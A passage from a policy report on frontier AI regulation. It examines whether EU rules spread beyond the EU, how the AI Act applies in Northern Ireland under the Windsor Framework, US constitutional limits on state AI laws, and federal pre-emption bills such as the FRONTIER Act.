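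Meta can also reduce its paperwork by choosing which models to release openly. The AI Act exempts free and open models from some documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open and kept its stronger Muse Wonder closed. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, observes that the exemption is built around this split. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, cited safety and capabilities as the reasons. A company might well keep its most valuable model closed even without the exemption.

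### Does the strictest standard spread?

The opposite of withholding is the "Brussels effect," a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined in 2012. Companies voluntarily apply EU standards to customers elsewhere because the EU market is too valuable to leave and separate versions cost more than a single strict one. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* links the term to the AI Act's legal reach over foreign companies, but that reach covers only what they supply to the EU. A harder test of the effect is whether they follow the same rules for customers elsewhere.

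The theory predicts that developers will respond differently to different duties. If European copyright rules kept certain books out of a training set, a developer would have to train a second model to use those books elsewhere, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, so most would train one model to the European standard. But a developer can change a feature, a release date or a privacy setting for one territory at little cost.

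Meta's response to privacy law fits the second half of this prediction. Meta gave Europeans a reduced assistant and kept European data out of its training, but it did not extend that protection to Americans. The Llama clause also set separate terms for Europe instead of one strict licence for the world.

Documents spread more easily, since a framework written for the Commission costs almost nothing to publish worldwide. OpenAI uses one framework for both the EU code and SB 53. This only partly supports the Brussels effect, because OpenAI and Anthropic both published safety frameworks in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act. The summaries of training content are better evidence, since companies now write them to meet an EU duty and anyone in the world can read them, but their quality is uneven. By the start of enforcement in August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries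 assessed, 20 still missing* found that most providers named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without identifying the version they had used, so readers cannot tell which pages went into the model.

Reports to regulators do the least for people in other markets. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, while California considered it below the state's reporting threshold. People in California could benefit from the EU's rule only if the Commission published or shared what it learned, or if OpenAI fixed the problem for every customer.

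Legislators outside the EU have adopted parts of its approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds a broad but imperfect consensus among American state bills, the AI Act and companies' voluntary frameworks, with disagreement over definitions and scope. It describes governments and companies as influencing each other, so the consensus is not entirely due to the EU. New York took its revenue test from California, creating what the National Law Review quotes as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

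## Northern Ireland: two sets of product rules inside one internal market

A developer that withholds a model from the EU can still sell it in the United Kingdom, which has no frontier safety law. Northern Ireland complicates that plan because, although it is part of the UK, manufacturers have had to meet EU product rules to sell there since January 2021. Great Britain has been free to set its own rules over the same period. Traders therefore have almost six years' experience of a split market, far more than AI developers have had with diverging safety laws.

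### The sea border and its two lanes

Northern Ireland has a land border of about 500 km with Ireland, an EU member state, and more than 200 roads cross it. Neither the British nor the Irish government wanted to put customs posts back on those roads after the 1998 peace agreement. When the UK left the EU's single market, the UK and the EU agreed that Northern Ireland would keep EU goods rules and that officials would check goods arriving from Great Britain instead. They called this arrangement the Northern Ireland Protocol, then revised it in 2023 and renamed it the Windsor Framework.

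Annex 2 of the Framework lists the EU laws on goods that apply in Northern Ireland. It has 47 subheadings, about 18 of them on food, animals and plants (Doherty, 2026, *Mapping the Windsor Framework and UK-EU Reset*). Others cover chemicals, toys, cosmetics and measuring instruments. The Framework does not cover most services, so it gives an accountant in Belfast no more right to serve clients in Dublin than an accountant in Leeds has.

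Suppose a supermarket chain sends two lorries from Liverpool to Belfast. The first is going to the chain's Belfast shop. The chain belongs to a trusted-trader scheme, so this lorry can use the green lane, with less paperwork and no customs duty. The second lorry will continue to Dublin and must use the red lane, where full EU customs procedures apply. Goods also go into the red lane if the trader cannot show that they will stay in the UK.

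The lane determines how much paperwork and checking a load gets, but not always which standards the goods must meet. Food that a registered retailer sends through the green lane can follow British food standards, and much of it carries a "Not for EU" label. A toy or a radio must meet EU product rules before a shop in Belfast can sell it, whichever lane it came through.

Trade in the other direction is easier. A manufacturer in Northern Ireland can sell its goods in Great Britain without new checks and in the EU without customs formalities. Great Britain also accepts the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules, on most manufactured goods. A company can therefore make one version to EU rules and sell it in Great Britain, Northern Ireland and the EU. If it makes only a British version, it cannot sell that version in Northern Ireland or the EU.

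### How a new EU law reaches Northern Ireland

The Framework has two procedures for applying changes in EU goods law to Northern Ireland. Article 13(3) covers EU acts that amend or replace a law already listed in the annexes. Northern Ireland must align with these changes as the EU makes them, as Deb and McManus (2026) explain in *European Commission Work Programme 2027*. Article 13(4) covers new acts, which apply only after the Joint Committee of UK and EU representatives adds them to the list. The Northern Ireland Assembly has a separate power under each procedure, and its *EU Law Scrutiny Tracker* distinguishes the two.

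| | Article 13(3) | Article 13(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of EU act | Amends or replaces a listed law | New law within the Framework's scope |
| If nobody acts | It applies | It does not apply |
| Assembly's power | Stormont brake | Applicability motion |
| Who decides in the end | UK government | UK and EU jointly |
| AI example | 2026 change to the Machinery Regulation | Most of the AI Act |

The Stormont brake lets 30 or more of the Assembly's 90 members, from at least two parties, ask the UK government to stop a change to a listed law. The change must differ significantly from the existing law and have a significant, lasting effect on everyday life in Northern Ireland. If the government accepts the request, it notifies the EU and the change does not apply. If the two sides then fail to agree, the EU can take remedial measures.

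In November 2026, 34 Assembly members asked the UK government to block a regulation that rewrites the EU's customs code and creates a customs authority. The Speaker forwarded their request (Poots, 2026). The Secretary of State for Northern Ireland refused it on 18 November, twelve days after receiving it, because he found that it did not meet all the criteria (Bryant, 2026). He argued that the reforms would simplify customs and that the EU had agreed to measures that would keep more than 99% of parcels to Northern Ireland outside a new handling fee. He added that the Stormont Brake is useful even when nobody uses it, because it encourages both sides to solve problems in advance. That may be true, but the minister who judges each request belongs to the government that must answer to the EU for the result. The government had also refused a request over chemical labelling in January 2025.

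A successful brake would create a third set of rules. If the EU tightened a listed AI provision and the UK blocked the change, the new version would apply in Ireland, the old version in Northern Ireland, and neither in Great Britain.

The Northern Ireland Assembly can vote on an applicability motion for a new EU act, which needs support from both unionist and nationalist members. The Assembly's *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets out when the government needs such a vote before it can agree to add the act. One exception applies when a minister concludes that the act would not create a new regulatory border between Great Britain and Northern Ireland. A minister used this exception for another EU regulation in January 2026 and promised in the Cabinet Office's *Schedule 6B Northern Ireland Act 1998* (2026) to publish the supporting evidence.

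### How the AI Act arrived

A small part of the AI Act applied in Northern Ireland from the start. Articles 103 to 107 and 109 amend EU laws on tractors, motorcycles, ships' equipment, railways and cars that Annex 2 already listed. They require the Commission to take account of the AI Act's safety requirements when it writes detailed rules for AI in those products. Because they amend listed laws, the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* page treats only these articles as a replacement act, open to the Stormont brake.

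The rest needed agreement under Article 13(4), as the UK Government (2024) told the Assembly a month after the EU adopted the Act. On 24 March 2025, the European Commission issued its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), reasoning that the Act concerns the internal market for goods "insofar as the free movement of products is concerned" and so falls within the Framework to that extent. EU governments approved the proposed position three weeks later.

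The two sides then spent more than a year on an "exchange of views", which the Framework requires before they decide. The exchange was still going on in December 2025 (UK Government, *Specialised Committee on the implementation of the Windsor Framework*, 2025) and ended on 7 May 2026 (UK Government, *Joint Statement following the meeting of the Specialised Committee*, 2026). The UK government issued a minister's statement and guidance on 4 November. Six days later the Joint Committee adopted *Decision No 3/2026 of the Joint Committee* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which adds the Act to Annex 2.

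Adding the AI Act to Annex 2 took 29 months from the Act's adoption. Amendments to laws already listed there apply more quickly. In the summer of 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, which was already in Annex 2. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026) told the Assembly that the machinery change would therefore apply in Northern Ireland under Article 13(3). Now that the AI Act is also listed, future amendments to the parts that apply in Northern Ireland will take effect there in the same way.

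Whether the Act creates a new regulatory border depends on the company. Great Britain has no AI rules that conflict with the Act, so a product that meets it can be sold on both sides of the Irish Sea. Most makers of AI products will also want to sell in the EU, so they must comply anyway. Barry Scannell, a specialist in AI law, told Irish Legal News (*AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK*) that this made the Commission's proposal "more symbolic than strictly necessary" in commercial terms. But for a British company that sells only within the UK, the Act adds a cost to selling in Belfast that it does not face in Liverpool.

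The Joint Committee did not add another technology law, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected devices and software. In the Cabinet Office's *Joint Statement on the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee, 10 November 2026* (2026), the co-chairs committed to looking for other ways to keep the Framework working well, much as Article 13(4) requires when the two sides cannot agree to add an act. Until they settle the matter, a connected device sold in Belfast may have to meet EU rules on AI but not the newest EU rules on cybersecurity.

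### Does the decision cover general-purpose models?

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/800* (2025) contains the wording that EU governments approved for the decision. That wording adds the AI Act only so far as the Act sets "conditions and technical specifications" for selling products, or for putting them into service where this affects their free movement. It leaves out three articles, two on aviation and one on collective lawsuits by consumers. It does not mention general-purpose models. If the final decision kept this wording, whether the Act's rules for those models apply in Northern Ireland depends on whether a model is a product.

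The first argument for including general-purpose models is that the drafters listed the articles they wanted to exclude, and the duties for these models were not among them. Those duties also apply when a provider places a model on the market, and the wording covers rules of that kind. A recital goes further than the operative text and refers to rules on "services that may affect the free movement of products". A model that answers questions for a device fits that description.

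The argument against is that the Framework deals with goods. A company that buys access to a model over the internet never takes possession of anything, and EU law normally treats such access as a service. Limiting the Framework to products would also have little effect if it still covered every rule about models. Downloaded weights are a harder case, because in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a British dispute over a software agent's compensation, that selling a permanent licence to downloaded software counted as a sale of goods. The ruling interpreted a directive on commercial agents, so it offers only limited guidance on how the Framework applies to weights.

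The Framework's purpose supports a narrow reading. EU product rules apply in Northern Ireland because a non-compliant kettle sold in Belfast can easily be driven to Dundalk. A user in Dundalk who wants a British account with an online model can reach a server in London as easily as one in Belfast, so applying the model duties in Northern Ireland would not reduce leakage into the EU.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models probably do not apply in Northern Ireland to a model sold only as an online service. They may apply to a model supplied inside a product, but no court has decided this. If they do, the Commission could probably enforce them directly, because the Windsor Framework gives EU institutions their usual powers over companies in the UK in matters covered by its goods rules.

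The question has little practical effect on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which already owe these duties because they sell in the EU. It would matter to a developer that stopped selling in the EU but kept selling in the UK.

### A chatbot and a smart speaker

Suppose a company in Leeds buys access to an American developer's model and uses it to sell an online chatbot that helps people plan meals. A customer in Belfast opens an account, and no goods cross the Irish Sea. On the narrow reading, the AI Act does not apply to this sale, and the customer has the same protection as one in Leeds. If the company also takes a customer in Dublin, the AI Act applies there directly, with or without the Framework.

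The company then builds the same model into a smart speaker. Because the speaker is a good, the company must already meet EU rules on radio equipment to sell it in Belfast. Under the AI Act, it must also design the assistant so that users know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. If the company put the model into a toy that needed an independent safety test, the Act's much heavier duties for high-risk systems could apply once they take effect. None of these EU rules would apply to the same speaker sold in Liverpool.

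It is hard to separate the product from the service in the speaker, which contains a microphone and a radio but sends each question to servers in the United States. If the Leeds company had duties in Belfast while the developer had none, it would be responsible for the model without the right to information that the AI Act gives companies building on other developers' models. This is a good reason to read the decision as covering models inside products.

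| | Online chatbot | Smart speaker with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| What crosses the Irish Sea | Data only | A box, with data afterwards |
| EU product rules in Belfast | None | Radio equipment and other listed laws |
| AI Act in Belfast | Probably not | Yes, for the speaker; unsettled for the model |
| What an official can inspect at the port | Nothing | The device, its CE mark and its papers |
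| Effect of a change of model next month | None on its legal position | May change whether the speaker complies |

Another problem could arise if the contract with the developer excludes use in the EU, because it is unclear whether that covers Northern Ireland. Meta's Llama clause named only the EU, so a start-up in Belfast kept rights that one in Dundalk lost. A developer that wants to avoid the AI Act now has reason to name Northern Ireland in its exclusions.

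### Companies that stopped selling

The clearest evidence of how firms respond to the split comes from consumer goods. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation took effect on 13 December 2024, and it applied in Northern Ireland automatically because it replaced a directive already listed in Annex 2. Anyone selling consumer products there must have a responsible person in the EU or Northern Ireland, whose name and address go with the goods. The seller must also assess each product's risks and keep the assessment on file. Some small online sellers in Great Britain, including makers of craft goods, stopped delivering to Northern Ireland. The evidence is mostly sellers' notices and press reports, which do not establish how common this was.

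Small firms leave because the fixed cost of compliance can exceed their profit from Northern Ireland, which has about 2.8% of the UK's population. Suppose a potter in Leeds sells £100,000 of goods a year online across the UK, spread evenly by population. Sales to Northern Ireland come to £2,800, and a 25% margin leaves £700 of profit. If a responsible person charges £400 a year and the paperwork takes £500 worth of time, the potter saves £200 by refusing orders from Northern Ireland. A pottery ten times larger earns £7,000 there and will probably pay these costs.

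A 2025 survey by the Federation of Small Businesses found that 58% of respondents faced challenges with trade between Great Britain and Northern Ireland. Over a third had stopped trading across the Irish Sea because of the new procedures. The survey covers only small businesses, and those with a grievance are more likely to answer. It also counts firms rather than measuring the value of their sales. If 35 firms that each sold £3,000 a year withdrew and 65 that each sold £500,000 stayed, 99.7% of the trade would remain. Customers could still lose a lot of choice, since small sellers often supply things that nobody else does. The government's own business survey also counts firms, but it is a better guide to how common withdrawal is because it draws its sample from the official register of firms.

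The Assembly voted 48 to 36 in December 2024 to keep the trading arrangements, with unionist members opposed. Because the vote lacked cross-community support, the law required an independent review. *Independent Review under Schedule 6A Northern Ireland Act 1998* (Benn, 2025) records that Lord Murphy, a former Northern Ireland Secretary, began the review on 9 January 2025 and reported six months later, and that the government had responded by 16 December. Murphy's recommendations included better official help for businesses that struggle with the rules. The review is based on consultation with politicians and businesses, so it is better evidence of what troubles traders than of how much trade they lost.

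Northern Ireland's economy as a whole does not look damaged. Its output has grown faster than the UK's since 2019, according to official figures. The Framework may have helped by giving manufacturers access to both markets, but much of the growth came from services, which it hardly covers. Trade with Ireland is more direct evidence of the Framework's effects. Ireland's goods imports from Northern Ireland rose 65% to almost €4 billion in 2021, the first year of the new rules, and its exports there rose 54% to about €3.7 billion, according to its Central Statistics Office. Part of this increase was recovery from the pandemic, and part was probably goods that had previously travelled through Great Britain. The rest suggests that some customers replaced British suppliers with Irish ones.

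If a shop in Belfast buys jam from Cork because its supplier in Kent has left the market, the total supply of jam may hardly change, but the jam now comes from a producer under EU rules. This is the reverse of leakage, since activity moves towards the stricter regime because only suppliers that comply with it can still sell in Belfast.

### Goods that travel onward into the EU

The EU worries about goods moving the other way, from Great Britain through Northern Ireland into Ireland. Goods that enter Northern Ireland through the green lane face no customs checks on the way into Ireland. A trader who declares that a load of food will stay in Belfast and then drives it to Dublin has committed evasion. The connecting factor is the trader's declaration, which is easy to falsify.

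In July 2022 the Commission opened four legal proceedings against the UK for not carrying out parts of the original Protocol, and warned that missing controls raised the risk of smuggling through Northern Ireland. It agreed not to pursue its cases once the two sides had agreed the Windsor Framework. As part of the deal, Great Britain's traders got the green lane, and in exchange the EU got safeguards such as labels, inspection facilities and better data.

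The UK has not delivered all the safeguards. In September 2026 the European Commission's *Joint Statement following the meeting of the Specialised Committee* (2026) recorded that the inspection facilities and the labels on individual food items worked effectively, but that progress was still needed on certificates, box labels and authorising only goods that comply. The co-chairs also noted that some customs arrangements needed attention. In November the Joint Committee agreed to "accelerate the delivery of the safeguards" in every area and to work towards all food moving under the rules.

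UK ministers or officials agreed to both statements, so both sides have acknowledged the gaps. The statements show that the controls are incomplete, but neither gives the quantity of goods that reached the EU unlawfully, so they are weaker evidence than a count of seizures or an estimate of the trade. Official monitoring is also slow. The Independent Monitoring Panel checks the government's promise that more than 80% of freight from Great Britain will move through the green lane. Its *Windsor Framework Independent Monitoring Report* (2026), on the second half of 2025, appeared on 24 November 2026, almost eleven months after that period ended.

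Aligning the rules on both sides would also remove the incentive for evasion. The UK and the EU have been negotiating an agreement on food, animal and plant health. Doherty reports that, according to the press, it could abolish export health certificates, which cost £200 each, and plant certificates, which cost £25. In return, Great Britain would follow EU food law as it changes. To do the same for frontier AI, Parliament would have to pass duties like the EU's, and the government has not introduced a bill to do so.

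### What the trade evidence can tell AI regulators

Small firms leave Northern Ireland because compliance has a fixed cost and the market is small, but a frontier developer's revenue there could exceed that cost. Suppose the developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns 4% of it in the UK. Northern Ireland's share by population would be about $56 million, almost three times the $20 million assumed for a full set of safety documents. If the developer already writes the documents for the EU, covering Northern Ireland adds almost no cost. The British craft sellers are therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI would do, though they may be a good guide to what a small company would do if it puts someone else's model into a device and sells a few hundred a year.

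The controls that work on the Irish Sea route depend on physical goods. Officials can stop a lorry, open a box, read a label and turn the load back. The smart speaker passes through the same port, but officials learn less from a successful inspection because the company can replace the model behind the speaker by changing a server setting. To learn which model the speaker uses in March, an authority would have to buy and test one, or demand the company's records. Those records are in Leeds if the company has no office in Northern Ireland, and the tests may need the cooperation of a developer in San Francisco.

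A chatbot doesn't pass through a checkpoint, so a developer that wanted to keep a model out of Northern Ireland, or offer a different version there, would have to work out for itself which users are there. An internet address doesn't reliably show whether a user is in Belfast or Manchester, because British networks often share addresses across the UK. The developer could ask for a postcode or billing address, but users can misstate these. If regulators insisted on treating Northern Ireland like the EU for online models, many developers would probably find it simplest to offer one version across the UK, either the EU version or a British version that doesn't comply with the rules in Northern Ireland.

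## Rules that reach across borders, and their legal limits

A port inspector cannot tell which AI model a smart speaker uses, so whether a safety rule applies must depend on facts that a developer cannot change by altering a server setting. Regulators can choose from at least six designs, each of which prevents a different way of avoiding the rules. In the United States, the Constitution limits how far a single state's rules can reach, and several bills in Congress would replace the states' frontier AI rules with federal ones.

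### Designs that close the gaps

Group-wide duties stop a developer from avoiding a threshold by dividing itself into smaller companies. The affiliate clauses in the state laws do this for revenue. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, also counts spending on AI development. It would treat a frontier developer as large if the developer and its affiliates had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion over the previous 36 months, and it would repeat the test every month. A joint venture with $450 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would therefore face the heavier duties that it avoids under SB 53. A laboratory with no revenue would still avoid those duties, because the bill requires both.

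The bill's definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so read literally it omits a parent that owns a developer directly. Congress could fix that with a few words. Group-wide duties would still require regulators to trace ownership through many companies and decide what counts as control. A developer could try to avoid these duties by using contracts in place of shares, for example by lending a laboratory money in return for exclusive rights to its models.

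If legal duties followed the model, they would bind whoever holds the weights. At present, a company that buys a finished model and only runs it has no frontier duties in any of the three states, and the FRONTIER Act also defines a developer by whether it trains models. If duties followed the model, a buyer would take on the seller's duties to secure the weights and report incidents, much as the buyer of contaminated land in the United States can become liable for cleaning it up. The buyer would often know less about the model than the seller did, and the rule could hardly work for open weights, which thousands of people can download.

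A developer could also distil the model and sell the copy, which has new weights. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how a narrow definition defeated an earlier law in a similar way. In 1992 Congress regulated devices that copied "digital musical recordings", but its definition left out music stored on computer hard drives. A federal appeals court later held that the law did not cover an early MP3 player because it copied its files from a hard drive. The article recommends relying less on proxy terms and reviewing rules often. The FRONTIER Act would have an official review its thresholds every two years, but the official could only raise them, not lower them if smaller models became dangerous.

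Market access rules such as the EU AI Act apply when a developer sells a model in the jurisdiction, so the developer cannot avoid them by moving its incorporation, chips or servers elsewhere. But residents have to wait or go without when a developer delays or withholds a model, and the rules do not cover models that a developer uses only in-house.

Reporting by cloud and chip owners would reveal training that a developer had moved or divided among companies. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million chip-hours. A regulator could ask cloud companies to report any customer that used more than a tenth of that, and a developer would then need at least ten providers to hide a run. Many customers who only run models would also exceed this limit, and cloud companies would have to hand over confidential information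 about them. Developers that own their chips would have to report their own use.

The Biden administration proposed a rule of this kind in January 2024, covering foreign customers of American cloud companies, but did not finalise it. A national rule also does not require providers in other countries to report anything. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, another paper listed by the Institute for Law & AI, assessed nine policy areas partly by how much room each left for regulatory arbitrage. It found strong benefits from international cooperation on overseeing compute providers.

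A rule requiring real local presence, like the substance requirements in banking, would address the empty subsidiary in Dublin that cannot examine its own model. Twenty engineers at €500,000 each would cost €10 million a year, which a large developer could afford but a small one could not. A developer might still hire capable staff and ignore their advice, so whether they can suspend the service matters more than how many there are.

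The EU can impose such a requirement more easily than California can. In *Granholm v. Heald* (2005), a case about wine shipments, the Supreme Court repeated that it is particularly suspicious of state laws that make businesses do work in the state when they could do it more efficiently elsewhere. A state would be legally safer asking for access to staff and records wherever they are.

Unlike the other five designs, recognition reduces the incentive for arbitrage without closing a route to it. If Illinois accepted an audit done for the EU, a developer would pay for one audit and save less by avoiding either territory. California's SB 53 already allows a narrow form of recognition by letting the state's emergency office accept incident reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict. However, developers may seek approval from the most lenient authority and use it everywhere. A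 government can limit this by recognising only named authorities, checking a sample of their decisions and keeping the right to withdraw recognition, though each safeguard reduces the saving.

### What a state may regulate outside its borders

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts infer from this a limit on the states, the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even where Congress has passed no law. *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo by the law firm Arnold & Porter for a group that represents start-ups, sets out how the doctrine might apply to AI. The best-established part of the doctrine bars states from favouring local businesses over outsiders. The three frontier laws treat a developer in Texas no worse than one in San Francisco, so a challenger would have to rely on the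 laws' effects outside the states that passed them.

The leading case on state laws that affect commerce in other states is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of certain pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in. Two groups of producers from other states sued, since most of the farms that would have to change were outside California. They argued that three older cases, about milk, spirits and beer, established an "almost per se" rule against any state law with the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere.

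The Supreme Court read those cases as being about deliberate discrimination against outsiders, which the pork producers had not alleged. All nine justices rejected the proposed rule, and California's law survived. A state may therefore set conditions on what companies sell to its residents, even if a company must change its operations in other states to comply. New York's duties for a model trained in Texas and sold in Manhattan closely fit this pattern.

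*Ross* left two arguments open. One is *Pike* balancing, under which a court can strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Three justices thought judges should not weigh such different things in a case like this one, but the other six kept the test. A frontier law would probably survive it if it cost a developer with $50 billion in revenue $20 million a year. A state rule that delayed every release nationwide, costing $820 million each time, would be much more likely to fail. The state rules that would give developers the strongest reason to move are therefore the most vulnerable in court.

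The other argument is that a state may not directly regulate dealings that have no connection to it. SB 53 sets no geographic limit on the developers it covers, so a developer that neither worked nor sold in California could make this argument, but OpenAI and Anthropic could not because they are headquartered in San Francisco.

*The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether a service can reliably tell which state a user is in. A developer that can do this can follow New York's rules for New Yorkers and other rules elsewhere. This reasoning supports state rules on chatbots more than rules on training, because a developer trains one model for everybody.

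Opponents of state AI laws have looked for ways around *Ross*. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI involves interstate commerce and speech far more than pork does. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes a separate constitutional test for laws that undermine the union's basic structure, which it says matters because *Ross* narrowed the older doctrine. The search for a new doctrine suggests that its supporters expect the old one to win few cases. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025), also critical of state rules, concludes that such disputes are moving from the courts to Congress and the president.

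### Lawsuits and the executive order

The best-known suits so far concern other AI laws. In August 2025 a federal judge in California struck down two state laws on election deepfakes, one because it conflicted with a federal internet statute and the other on free-speech grounds. In December 2025 xAI sued over a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and a judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. xAI also sued Colorado in April 2026 over its law on discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department joined that suit, and the legislature replaced the law in May.

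The frontier AI laws could also face a free-speech challenge, since they compel companies to publish documents. Defenders of the laws would answer that the documents describe the companies' own safety practices, and that courts accept many such disclosure requirements.

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. In it, he told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. An executive order cannot itself displace a state statute. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois followed in July.

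The White House has also asked Congress to act. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports the White House's view that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

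Congress could set a minimum that states may exceed, as it does for wages. Developers would still face different rules above the minimum, but no state could attract them by going below it. Congress could instead pre-empt state law, which means displacing it with federal law on the same subject. If the federal law bars states from setting stricter rules, its standard is also a maximum.

Pre-emption would end arbitrage between states, whatever the federal standard was. Suppose Congress required only a published framework, imposed no audit and barred states from adding one. A developer would gain nothing by moving from Illinois to Texas. But this would not make models safer, and the independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028, one of the few outside checks on models, would never begin.

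The better choice depends on the kind of duty. A developer that sells nationwide must already meet the strictest state's disclosure rules, so it has little to gain from differences between states, and a federal floor is enough. But a state that alone imposed delays or gave itself the power to block a model might lose training work and face a *Pike* challenge. Only Congress can impose those measures without giving developers a reason to move work to another state.

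The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress rarely displaces state law without replacing it with a federal rule, and that major pre-emption laws have usually been bipartisan. They tend to pass after state laws begin to conflict but before they become entrenched. By that measure, late 2026 is a favourable time for such a law. Some states still want stricter rules. According to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, a Massachusetts proposal would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk every four months. But CSIS found that the most demanding state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law.

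### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that the draft would suspend state rules on AI development, but not on use, for three years. It also reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, calling pre-emption a "non-starter", and reported that the draft would displace the California law on training data that xAI had failed to get a court to suspend. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework so far but opposed passing it as written, and wanted narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

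According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill that followed would require large developers to have a framework that meets federal minimum requirements and to undergo an annual audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months would also need continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation lasting a year. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

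The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a new finding. Violating an order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day. Because the power covers development and internal use, a developer could not avoid it by moving a model between states or keeping it in-house.

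In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, although the word "new" could leave room to argue that existing laws survive. The bill would replace three sets of rules with one, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and seek penalties. The sponsors defend the single set of rules as a way to avoid a patchwork in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, concedes that the bill is "not perfect" and only a first step. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action since the House referred the bill to two committees in July.

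Senators were working on a separate draft. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

Companies have also written proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's framework specified the pre-emption of state rules in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that the federal safety rules would depend on. If Congress enacted pre-emption before the rest, state rules would end before the federal ones worked.

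Anthropic met the same criticism in October, when Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could stop a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued it might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release.

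Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published ideas into legislative language for a few offices and left out some of what it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so a weak text becomes the starting point for negotiation. This objection is persuasive, especially for a bill that pre-empts state law, because states could not fix the weaknesses afterwards.

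Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A single state could not easily impose that wait, because engineers in another state could start using the model at once. Under a federal rule, developers could avoid the wait only by moving abroad, which the president has strong powers to prevent.

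In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) describes a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they bind. A 90-day wait would cost Anthropic money too, but it could also protect the leading developers if smaller rivals found the assessments harder to afford. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) notes that Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and may pass a bill, though the White House might resist it.

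### When a weak rule makes products less safe

If federal law barred states from regulating the development of AI models but let them regulate use, most duties could fall on the companies that adapt the models. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* to show how this can lower safety.

In one model, a developer builds a general-purpose system and chooses how much to invest in its safety. A specialist company then adapts the system for a particular use and can add more safety. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. Each pays for the safety it adds, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both. If either company withdraws, neither earns anything.

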